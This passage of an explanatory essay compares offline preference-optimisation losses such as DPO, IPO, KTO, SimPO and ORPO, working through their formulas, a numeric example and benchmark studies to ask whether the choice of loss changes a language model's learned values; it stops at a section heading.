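# Do Different Offline Preference Losses Give Language Models Different Values?

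## Preference losses and what it means for a model to have values

An offline preference loss is an objective for training a language model directly on a fixed set of labelled answers, without sampling new ones during training. The data are usually preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed the best-known of these losses, DPO, and within about a year other groups had added more, including IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO.

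Papers in this field mostly compare the losses by how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers and how much memory training takes. Whether the choice of loss also affects a model's values is a separate question. Two developers might start from the same model and the same preference pairs, pick different losses, and end with models that favour different answers, take different stances when a user asks for a judgement, or respond differently to prompts unlike any in the data. Or the two models might differ only in how far each has moved from the starting model. Telling these outcomes apart requires the formulas for the losses.

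### From imitation to preferences

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) sorts the later training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to follow instructions by training it to imitate given answers. Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons between answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, trains the model on tasks with checkable results. Offline preference losses belong to preference fine-tuning, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and of "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". This description matters for the study of values because a pair of compared answers can teach a model to write longer paragraphs as readily as it can teach a moral stance.

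Preference training penalizes a model for favoring bad answers, which imitation alone does not do. The SFT loss is high when the model gives the target answer a low probability, but not when it gives a bad answer a high one. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) showed the effect in OPT-350M, a small model fine-tuned only on the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs. The log-probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the chosen answers, and was sometimes higher. The model had learned what such dialogue looks like, but not which of two replies an annotator would pick.

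Learning from comparisons takes an assumption about how people make them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and sets the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change the predictions. Because each answer has a single reward, all the answers to a prompt fall into a single order. The model therefore cannot represent annotators who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences do show such cycles.

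The older route from comparisons to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes two steps after SFT. Developers first fit a reward model, often the SFT network with an extra layer that outputs one number. They do so by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the preference pairs, where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. They then train the policy π, which is the language model regarded as a probability distribution over answers, to maximise

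E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the answers. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The procedure is computationally demanding because the optimiser must sample answers from the policy throughout training and hold additional networks in memory.

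### How DPO removes the reward model

The penalised objective has a known solution. For any reward function, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy π* is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled. The rescaling term Z(x), called the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

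This solution is of little direct use, since the sum in Z(x) runs over all possible texts. DPO gets around the obstacle by reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. What remains is

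r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = βh, with h = log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)].

The margin h is how much more the chosen answer's log-probability has risen, relative to the reference policy, than the rejected answer's. Under Bradley–Terry, the annotator picks y⁺ with probability σ(βh). The standard way to fit a probability to observed choices is to minimise its negative logarithm, so the DPO loss is −log σ(βh). Computing it takes only the log-probabilities of the two given answers under the policy and the reference policy, so the developer needs no separate reward model and no sampling. The policy replaces the reward model's score with its own, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which is called the implicit reward.

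The equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum, but real training runs stop before reaching it. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the KL constraint holds for DPO only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the policy during training. Two losses with the same optimum can therefore still produce different models, and whether they do cannot be determined from the derivation alone.

### Six losses in one notation

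The same substitution works with functions other than −log σ. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat reward learning as a classification problem, where the task is to predict which answer the annotator preferred from the gap between the two rewards. Statisticians have developed many losses for such problems, and replacing the reward gap with βh turns each one into an offline preference loss. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO and the hinge loss gives SLiC.

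Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to avoid relying on the Bradley–Terry model. Its loss, (h − 1/(2β))², pulls the margin h towards a fixed target of 1/(2β). A margin above the target is penalised as much as one equally far below it. Tang and colleagues write the loss as (βh − 1)², which has the same shape but places the target at 1/β, twice as high for a given β. Such differences matter when a comparison uses the same β for several losses.

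Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) has two forms. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) applied the hinge to raw log-probabilities, max(0, δ − log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x)), and added an imitation term to keep the model near its SFT starting point. Their formula does not use a reference policy. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a variant that measures each probability relative to the reference policy. This gives max(0, 1 − βh), which is zero once βh reaches 1. *Cal-DPO* (2024) and Tang and colleagues analyse this variant, but experiments do not always use it. The SLiC baseline in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) is the original form with its imitation term.

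Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) falls outside this family. It draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO needs no pairs. Each answer is labeled desirable or undesirable, and the loss compares the log-ratio of the current policy to the reference policy, s(y) = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with a baseline z₀. The baseline is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference, estimated by mismatching prompts and answers within a batch. If training raises the scores of good answers by moving the whole policy, the baseline rises too and the loss does not improve. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count. To train on ordinary preference data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable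 answer.

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference policy. Meng and colleagues observed that a model generates text from its own probabilities alone, whereas DPO trains the ratio of those probabilities to a reference model's. They replaced the ratio with the average log-probability per token, a(y). Averaging is necessary because longer answers tend to have lower total log-probability, so a loss on the total would push the model to inflate the probability of long answers whenever the chosen one was longer. SimPO also requires the chosen answer to lead by a target margin γ. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5, which is not comparable with the β of 0.1 common elsewhere because SimPO's β multiplies a per-token average.

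Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) merges SFT and preference training into one stage. Hong and colleagues keep the imitation loss on the chosen answer and add a term that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected answers. The log-odds of an answer are o(y) = log[P(y)/(1 − P(y))], where P(y) = e^(a(y)) is its length-averaged likelihood. A coefficient λ, between 0.1 and 0.25 in their main experiments, sets the weight of the comparison term relative to the imitation loss.

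| Loss | Formula for one example | Data | Reference policy | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | preference pairs | yes | pairwise |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | preference pairs | yes | pairwise |
| SLiC hinge | max(0, 1 − βh) | preference pairs | yes (none in the original SLiC-HF) | pairwise |
| KTO | desirable: λ_D[1 − σ(β(s(y) − z₀))]; undesirable: λ_U[1 − σ(β(z₀ − s(y)))] | single answers with a good or bad label | yes | pointwise |
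| SimPO | −log σ(β·a(y⁺) − β·a(y⁻) − γ) | preference pairs | no | pairwise |
| ORPO | −a(y⁺) − λ·log σ(o(y⁺) − o(y⁻)) | preference pairs | no | pairwise, plus imitation of the chosen answer |

The last column separates pairwise from pointwise losses, a distinction central to the comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026). A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores. A pointwise loss scores each answer separately, so its value also depends on whether the gap opened because the good answer's score rose or because the bad answer's score fell.

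### One pair, with numbers

Suppose a user asks what to do about a colleague who pads expense claims. The chosen answer advises reporting the colleague, and the rejected answer advises talking to the colleague privately first. The reference policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −44, so the rejected answer is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely. In this example, β is 0.1.

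At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so h = 0 and the DPO loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After some updates, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 1 to −49 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 3 to −47. This makes h = 4, βh = 0.4 and σ(0.4) = 0.599, which lowers the loss to 0.513. The implicit reward is now +0.1 for the chosen answer and −0.3 for the rejected one, so the ranking matches the annotator's. But the model is still e², or about seven, times as likely to produce the rejected answer as the chosen one.

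The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had dropped to −52 and the rejected answer to −50. The changes would then be −2 and −6, so the margin would again be 4 and the loss 0.513, although both answers had become less probable and the lost probability had gone to other answers. A fall in the probability of the chosen answer during preference training is called likelihood displacement. It can happen under DPO because the loss depends only on how the chosen answer's change compares with the rejected answer's.

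Updates shrink as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient raises log π(y⁺|x) and lowers log π(y⁻|x) with a weight of β · σ(−βh). In this example, the factor σ(−βh) is 0.50 at the start, 0.40 when the margin reaches 4 and 0.12 when it reaches 20. Pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly get the largest updates, and the weight never reaches zero. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

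Other losses score the same policy differently. IPO with β = 0.1 reaches zero loss at h = 5. At that point the chosen answer has made up five of the six units of log-probability that separated it from the rejected answer, so the rejected answer is still almost three times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves more generally that if the reference policy favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability, a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair the wrong way round. SimPO has no reference policy and uses the model's own average log-probability per token. If both answers have 50 tokens, the averages at h = 4 are −0.98 for the chosen answer and −0.94 for the rejected one, so SimPO's score puts the pair in the wrong order even though DPO's score for the same model puts it in the right one.

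### Three senses of "values"

The colleague example contains two conflicting candidates for what the model "values". It helps to separate three senses of the word, none of which depends on what, if anything, a language model cares about.

In the narrowest sense, a model's values are the ranking of answers given by its implicit reward. This ranking can be computed for any pair of answers, and DPO and its relatives train it directly. But the implicit reward measures change relative to the reference policy, so a model can move toward the answer annotators preferred and still favour the other one. This is common. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-likelihood in only about half of the training pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when annotators contradict one another on a prompt and the reference policy favours the minority's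 answer strongly enough, the optimal DPO policy still produces that answer, even though its implicit reward ranks the majority's answer higher.

A model's expressed values are the stances it takes, on average, when asked questions that call for a judgement. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "values". Researchers measure expressed values by collecting many answers and classifying the position in each. An expressed value depends on the whole distribution over answers, including answers that appear in no preference pair. It also depends heavily on the reference policy, since a stance that starts out 400 times more likely than the alternative can persist through a good deal of training against it.

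The most demanding sense of "values" concerns how a model behaves on unfamiliar prompts. A model trained on preference pairs about office etiquette may be given a question about hospital triage, or the same etiquette question in another language. Deployed models normally face this kind of distribution shift, a difference between the prompts or answers seen in training and those encountered in use. If "values" means dispositions that a model carries from one situation to the next, they would have to show in its behaviour under distribution shift.

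Two losses can agree in one of these senses and differ in another because the training data constrain the policy so little. In a minimal example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, there are three possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, and the data compare only the first two. If the first always wins and β = 0.5, the IPO loss is at its minimum whenever the first answer is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.658, 0.242 and 0.100 satisfy this condition, and so do 0.073, 0.027 and 0.900. Both policies rank the first two answers the same way, but the second policy gives the third answer 90% of the time, even though no annotator judged that answer.

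A language model has far more than three possible answers, and most are not in the data. Their probabilities after training depend on the starting point, the path of the optimisation and how the network shares parameters between texts. The choice of loss could affect the result through any of these factors. ORPO's imitation term directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, KTO compares each answer with a baseline, and a pairwise loss allows the probabilities of both answers to rise or fall together. If two models agree on the trained ranking, that is therefore only weak evidence that they take the same stances. Similarly, matching stances on a fixed questionnaire are weak evidence that two models will agree on unfamiliar prompts, because they may have learned different rules for answering the questionnaire.

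### Degree and direction

When two losses produce different models, the models can differ in degree or in direction. They differ in degree if the losses move the model the same way by different amounts, and in direction if the losses lead it to favour different answers or stances. Suppose an SFT model supports banning cars from a city centre in 50 of 100 sampled answers. After training on the same set of pairs, a model trained with one loss supports the ban in 60 answers and a model trained with another supports it in 75. These two models differ in degree, and a developer could probably remove the difference by changing β or the length of training. If a third loss lowered the number to 35 on the same pairs, its model would differ from the others in direction, and choosing a loss would amount to choosing a stance.

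A single comparison can make a difference of degree look like a difference of kind. In the expenses example, a private word is still the likelier answer at a margin of 4, but reporting is likelier at a margin of 8. Two DPO runs with different settings could end on opposite sides of that threshold and seem to hold opposite views, even though one had only moved further in the same direction. A fair test varies β for each loss and compares models that have moved equally far from the reference policy. If those models agree, the earlier disagreement was a difference of degree.

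The clearest published example of DPO and IPO favouring different answers more likely reflects sampling or unfinished optimisation than the goals of the two losses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues constructed four answers. The last beats each rival 75% of the time, while the first beats one rival 99% of the time and usually loses to the other two. In their simulation with a regularisation strength of 0.1, IPO picked the last answer and DPO picked the first, which they attributed to the lopsided 99%. But when every pair is equally frequent, an exact Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, which is 75% for the last answer and about 50% for the first. Because the example uses a uniform reference policy, DPO's exact optimum would then also favour the last answer.

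There are three main views on how much the loss matters. The first is that the losses are interchangeable, with only small differences in degree once a developer has tuned each one properly. The second is that each loss has a different target, because its formula defines its own optimum and some of those optima favour different answers. The third is that the preference data and the earlier supervised fine-tuning (SFT) determine a model's values, and the loss does little more than set how strongly the data change what SFT put in place.

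## The view that the losses are interchangeable

Mathematics supports the view that tuned losses are interchangeable for several of them, because they approximate the same count of errors and begin training with the same update. Benchmark support is less consistent. Models trained with different tuned losses often score about the same, but on some tasks pairwise losses clearly outperform pointwise ones.

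### Substitutes for one count of errors

Tang and colleagues treat reward learning as classification, so they start from the 0–1 loss, which counts the pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Training cannot minimise this count directly, because a small change in the model's parameters usually leaves it the same, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow.

The usual remedy is to replace the count with a convex function f of the reward gap, a bowl-shaped or steadily flattening curve that, unlike the count, has a slope. DPO, IPO and SLiC all use such functions, and Tang and colleagues turned three more (the exponential, truncated quadratic and Savage losses) into new preference losses.

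The loss function must slope downwards where the reward gap is zero, so that it is lowest where the chosen answer has the higher reward. Tang and colleagues connect this requirement to Bayes consistency, the property that the fitted gap has the same sign as the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the model has only this comparison to fit. The logistic loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.41 in A's favour, the squared loss at 0.20 and the hinge loss at 1. All three favour A, but by different amounts. With more than two answers, however, the optima of different losses can rank the answers differently.

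### The first training step

Training moves a model's parameters against the gradient of the loss, the list of slopes that gives the direction of steepest increase. For any loss of the form f(βh), the chain rule gives the downhill direction as

−∇f(βh) = −βf′(βh) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

The reference policy is frozen, so its log-probabilities contribute nothing to the bracket. The bracket is the same for every loss in the family and gives the direction that widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Only the number in front of it depends on f.

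At the first step h is 0 for every pair, so the number in front is always −βf′(0). Summed over a batch, the gradient is a constant times the same vector. DPO, IPO and the hinge loss thus start in exactly the same direction on any dataset. Applying the same formula to the other losses gives these weights:

| Loss | Weight on raising the chosen answer | Weight on lowering the rejected answer | Same for every pair? |
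|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β/2 | β/2 | yes |
| IPO | 1/β | 1/β | yes |
| SLiC hinge | β | β | yes |
| KTO | λ_D·β/4 | λ_U·β/4 | yes |
| SimPO | βw/n⁺ | βw/n⁻ | no |
| ORPO | [1 + λv/(1 − P(y⁺))]/n⁺ | [λv/(1 − P(y⁻))]/n⁻ | no |

Here n⁺ and n⁻ are the lengths of the two answers in tokens, w = σ(γ − β[a(y⁺) − a(y⁻)]), and v = σ(o(y⁻) − o(y⁺)).

At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.05 for DPO and 10 for IPO, so under plain gradient descent IPO's first step would be 200 times as long. Most developers instead use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. This cancels any constant factor, so the first updates are almost identical. They therefore change all of the model's behaviour in almost the same way, including its stances on questions that appear in no preference pair.

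KTO matches DPO here if λ_D = λ_U. At the start of training, the policy has not yet moved, so KTO's baseline z₀ is zero and both halves of a split pair have weight β/4. The match holds over the whole dataset but not necessarily within a single batch, which may contain only one half of a pair. If λ_D and λ_U differ, the match fails even over the whole dataset, because KTO then raises desirable answers more or less strongly than it lowers undesirable ones.

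SimPO is an exception because it averages over tokens. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write ten preference losses in one gradient form and compare the weights on the two answers. The ratio of the chosen answer's weight to the rejected answer's is 1 for DPO, while for SimPO it is the rejected answer's length divided by the chosen answer's. If the chosen answer has 50 tokens and the rejected one 200, SimPO weights the chosen answer's gradient four times as heavily. DPO's reference policy sets every score to zero at the start of training, so DPO initially weights all pairs equally. SimPO has no reference policy, so from the start it gives more weight to pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly. In the expenses example, with β = 2 and γ = 1, w is 0.78, but it would be 0.68 if the starting model had favoured the chosen answer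 by the same amount.

ORPO is an exception because its supervised term raises the probability of the chosen answer regardless of the rejected one. With λ = 0.1, the weight on the chosen answer in the expenses example is almost twelve times the weight on the rejected answer, so ORPO's first step mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen answer.

A loss's name does not always show which group it belongs to. Yuan and colleagues point out that TRL, a widely used training library, averages IPO's log-probabilities over tokens. Like SimPO, that version of IPO depends on answer length, and its first gradient is no longer parallel to DPO's. The original SLiC-HF has an imitation term, so it differs from DPO in the same way ORPO does.

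### After the first step

Once the margins move away from zero, each loss begins to weight pairs in its own way. Tang and colleagues examined how this starts by expanding the loss around h = 0:

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h².

The linear term favors a larger margin, and the squared term keeps the policy near the reference. As long as the approximation is good, any smooth loss behaves like IPO with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This ratio is ½ for the logistic loss, so DPO with β = 0.1 starts out like Tang and colleagues' form of IPO with β = 0.05, and a developer can remove the difference by changing β. The argument does not cover the hinge loss, which has a kink and, near zero, no squared term.

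DPO and IPO resemble each other for longer when β is smaller. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuning experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO, far below the usual 0.1. At those values, a pair whose margin has reached 100 still has 85% of its initial weight under DPO and 80% under IPO. At β = 0.1, DPO's weight on the same pair would be almost zero, and IPO would push the margin back down towards 5.

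Runs can still diverge later in training. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) compared losses on a task in which a model had to learn new facts, using the same data, learning rate and random seed. On questions about long texts, the best checkpoints of DPO, IPO and KTO scored 56.0%, 55.7% and 56.1%. By the end of training, DPO and KTO had fallen to about 54.5% and IPO to 46.0%. Whether the losses look equal can therefore depend on which checkpoint a developer keeps. The comparison used a single run per loss and the length-averaged version of IPO, so it is weak evidence about which loss is more stable in general.

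### Summarisation with tuned losses

Tang and colleagues tested their six losses on summarisation. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true standard of quality, then trained policies for 20,000 steps with each loss over a range of β values. Every 2,000 steps they recorded how often the policy's summaries beat those of a fixed opponent and how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence.

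For every loss, quality rose as the policy moved away from the reference, then fell as it moved too far. The curves looked alike and reached similar peak quality at similar distances. The β that reached the peak was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. In a further test with a language model as judge, the losses performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

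This is good evidence that the losses differ in degree on this task, because it compares models that have moved equally far. But the measurement of distance has a weakness, because an offline loss restrains the policy only on the answers in the dataset, whereas KL divergence is an average over answers the policy produces. Tang and colleagues found that the two measures moved together near the reference policy but not further from it, so a similar penalty on the training pairs does not guarantee a similar change in what the model writes.

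Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a broader comparison of eight losses. They classify DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO as pairwise, and APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT as pointwise. They did not include KTO. For most losses they searched at least six values of β and several learning rates, and they reported the best result for each.

They first had to change ORPO by moving its supervised term into a separate SFT stage and adding a β to the comparison term, so that all eight losses started from an SFT model. In a preliminary test on the 8-billion-parameter model, separating the stages raised ORPO's win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. The finding that ORPO resembles DPO therefore applies to a version whose loss lacks the supervised term that set it apart.

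On summaries of Reddit posts, 3-billion-parameter models trained with the eight tuned losses beat the reference summaries in 87.2% to 92.6% of comparisons, compared with 35.6% for the SFT model. Seven of the eight scored between 90.2% and 92.6%. With 500 test posts, sampling error is about 2.5 points either way for each figure, so the order of those seven is weak evidence that any one loss is better than another.

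### The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses

The losses produced different scores on a harder task. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama models on UltraFeedback, about 61,000 preference pairs covering writing, code, reasoning and general knowledge. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares their answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The scores below are win rates corrected for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

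| Loss | Type | Reddit summaries, 3B model | AlpacaEval 2, 3B model | AlpacaEval 2, 8B model | Best β, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 0.003 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 0.001 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 1.0 |
| ORPO (two-stage) | pairwise | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 0.5 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 0.003 |
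| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 0.0003 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 0.0003 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 0.1 |

At 8 billion parameters, the pairwise losses score within 1.5 points of one another, and all of them beat every pointwise loss, with an average gap of 5.1 points. The pairwise group still ranks above the pointwise group when each loss is scored by the average of its three best settings, so the result does not depend on one lucky setting per loss. Mistral 7B, a model from another developer, showed the same separation.

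Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the gap with a permutation test. Eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if the type of loss made no difference, the actual division would have a 1 in 70 chance of producing the largest gap in favour of the pairwise group. It did produce the largest gap, which gives p = 0.014, the lowest value possible in this test. All four measures used at this size gave the same p-value, but they were taken on the same eight models, so they are not independent confirmations. At 3 billion parameters, two of the four measures gave that p-value, and on a third, MT-Bench, the groups were practically tied.

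Their explanation starts from how the two types of loss respond when both answers' scores shift together. Cal-DPO, for example, has two squared terms that pull the chosen answer's log-ratio towards 1/(2β) and the rejected answer's towards −1/(2β), which are 5 and −5 when β = 0.1. In the expenses example, changes of +1 and −3 gave the same DPO loss as changes of −2 and −6. Cal-DPO's squared terms add up to 20 in the first case and 50 in the second, where training with Cal-DPO pushes both scores back up.

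Preference data may contain some prompts for which both answers deserve high scores and others for which both deserve low ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues call this prompt-specific bias. They propose that a pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to remove the bias, leaving less for ranking the difficult pairs, while a pairwise loss does not remove it. The gap between the two types of loss should therefore appear at intermediate difficulty, because the model has enough capacity to do both on an easy task, and neither type of loss performs well on a task that is too hard.

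They tested the idea on tiny neural networks trained to score pairs of numbers. When they added a constant to both answers' quality on half of the prompts, pairwise losses ranked pairs more accurately than the other losses in networks with three hidden units. The difference disappeared in networks with more than four units, and the results overlapped in networks with one. Without the added constant, all the losses were equally accurate at every size. The experiment shows that prompt-specific bias can produce such a gap, but the evidence that it did so in the Llama models is weaker. After pairwise training, a larger share of the variation in scores was between prompts at 8 billion parameters, as predicted, but the results were mixed at 3 billion. It is also easy to label a difficulty "intermediate" after seeing where the gap appeared.

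The gap is harder to dismiss than the explanation for it. In experiments on mathematics, Gorbatovski and colleagues held the scoring formula fixed and changed only whether the loss used the difference between two scores (pairwise) or each score separately (pointwise). With the AlphaPO score, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 31.6% across six benchmarks with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise loss. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the two averages were almost level, at 29.5% and 29.2%.

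These results limit the first-step argument, because losses that start training in the same direction can still produce models that score differently. By their formulas, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all make a first update parallel to DPO's, yet they finish 3.6 to 5.0 points below DPO and IPO on AlpacaEval 2 at 8 billion parameters. Tuning β did not remove the difference. The search for APO-Zero included the learning rate and β that worked best for DPO. At those settings the two losses make almost the same first update, so they must have diverged later in training.

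### Twenty losses on mathematics

By contrast, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared many losses without searching for the best settings of each. Li trained Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, on preference pairs made from the models' own solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li compared 20 losses, including DPO, using five random seeds for each.

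None of the other 19 losses was significantly better than DPO, which solved 49.8% of the test problems. ORPO had the highest score, 53.9%, and SimPO had the lowest, 38.2%. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li concludes that changing the loss changes the score by about 1 point, while changing the size of the model changes it by about 50.

ORPO's result does not show that it is equivalent to DPO. Its lead of 4.1 points has a p-value of 0.013, which would be significant in a single comparison. Such a result is more likely to arise by chance among 19 comparisons, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction and required p below 0.0026. This correction also makes real differences easier to miss. Based on the reported variation between seeds, the uncorrected 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead is roughly 1 to 7 points. The lead would have needed to be about 6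 points to pass the corrected threshold. Li states that the design had 80% power to detect a gap of 1 point, but that gap is smaller than the standard error of the comparison.

The seeds may also be less informative than they appear. Li found that the training software had ignored the seed when shuffling the data, so runs with different seeds were identical. After fixing the fault, Li retrained the five main methods at this size, and their ranking did not change. In the 20-loss comparison, however, 12 of the losses each had exactly the same final training loss for all five seeds.

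SimPO's deficit probably comes largely from its settings. Li describes using each method's published defaults, but ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) arrived at 1.0 to 1.5 in a separate search. The ratio γ/β is SimPO's target for how far the chosen answer's average log-probability per token should exceed the rejected answer's. Meng and colleagues' recommended ranges put it between 0.2 and 0.75. In Li's runs it was 5, which means making the average token of the chosen answer about 150 times as probable as that of the rejected one. The pressure to widen the gap would hardly have eased during training, and SimPO has no reference policy to keep the model close to its starting point.

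SimPO came much closer to DPO in a tuned comparison, which suggests that tuning matters a lot. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained larger Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics, the best β for SimPO was 20, or 200 times Li's value. SimPO then trailed DPO by about 1.3 points across six benchmarks, and on GSM8K alone by 4.0 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.5 at 14 billion. The models and training data differ from Li's, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of β. But SimPO trailed by 11.5 points with Li's settings and by a few points with these, so the results do not establish a fixed disadvantage.

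Li also found that SimPO scored worst at 1.5 billion parameters but best at 7 billion, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Much of this reversal reflects formatting. The benchmark's strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while its flexible scoring takes the final number anywhere in the text. Under flexible scoring at 7 billion parameters, DPO leads with 85.0% and SimPO drops to 81.0%, behind IPO and KTO as well. The model trained with SimPO had learned to present answers in the expected form more reliably than the models trained with the other losses, which is a difference in behaviour but not in mathematical ability.

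Li's comparison of trained and untrained tasks is the finding most relevant to values. The 1.5-billion-parameter models' scores on GSM8K differed by up to 19.3 points, but their average scores on three general benchmarks of science questions and everyday reasoning differed by at most 0.47 points. Li infers that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter outside the training distribution.

The 19.3-point gap overstates the role of the loss because it is between SimPO and a reinforcement learning method that samples new answers during training. The offline preference losses in that comparison span 13.6 points, or 3.2 without SimPO. The 0.47-point gap on the general benchmarks cannot show that different kinds of training have the same effect, because training on school mathematics barely changed those scores. The untrained model averaged 59.3%, and every trained model was within 0.3 points of it.

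### From equal scores to equal values

Neither Gorbatovski and colleagues nor Li asked the trained models to take a stance. Mathematics problems have one correct answer, so accuracy on them doesn't measure the values a model expresses. AlpacaEval 2 comes closer because a judge chooses between two open-ended answers, but the win rate shows only how often a model wins. Two models could each win 28% of the comparisons on different questions, or win on the same question with opposite advice if the judge found both answers clear and helpful.

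In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained models of several sizes over a dense grid of DPO settings and found that performance depended strongly on the learning rate and β. The settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs were only weakly related to those that did best on benchmarks, and Mahadik concludes that developers must tune for the particular model, dataset and evaluation. Two losses tuned to the same win rate may therefore produce models at different distances from the reference policy, and one may have changed a stance more than the other.

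The first-step argument is in one way stronger evidence about values than the benchmarks are, because it applies to every answer a model might give, not only those a judge scores. But it covers only DPO, IPO without length averaging, the hinge loss without an imitation term, and KTO with balanced weights, and it becomes less reliable as the margins grow. For SimPO and the original ORPO, the only evidence for interchangeability is benchmark scores.

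## The view that each loss aims at a different result

The case for treating the losses as interchangeable rests on how training starts and how the finished models score. Critics of that view compare the policies each loss would produce if training ran until the loss could fall no further, and these policies differ. When 60% of annotators favour an answer, the hinge loss is lowest at a margin ten times as large as IPO's for the same β, and no choice of β makes the two margins match on every prompt.

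### A common objective for DPO and IPO

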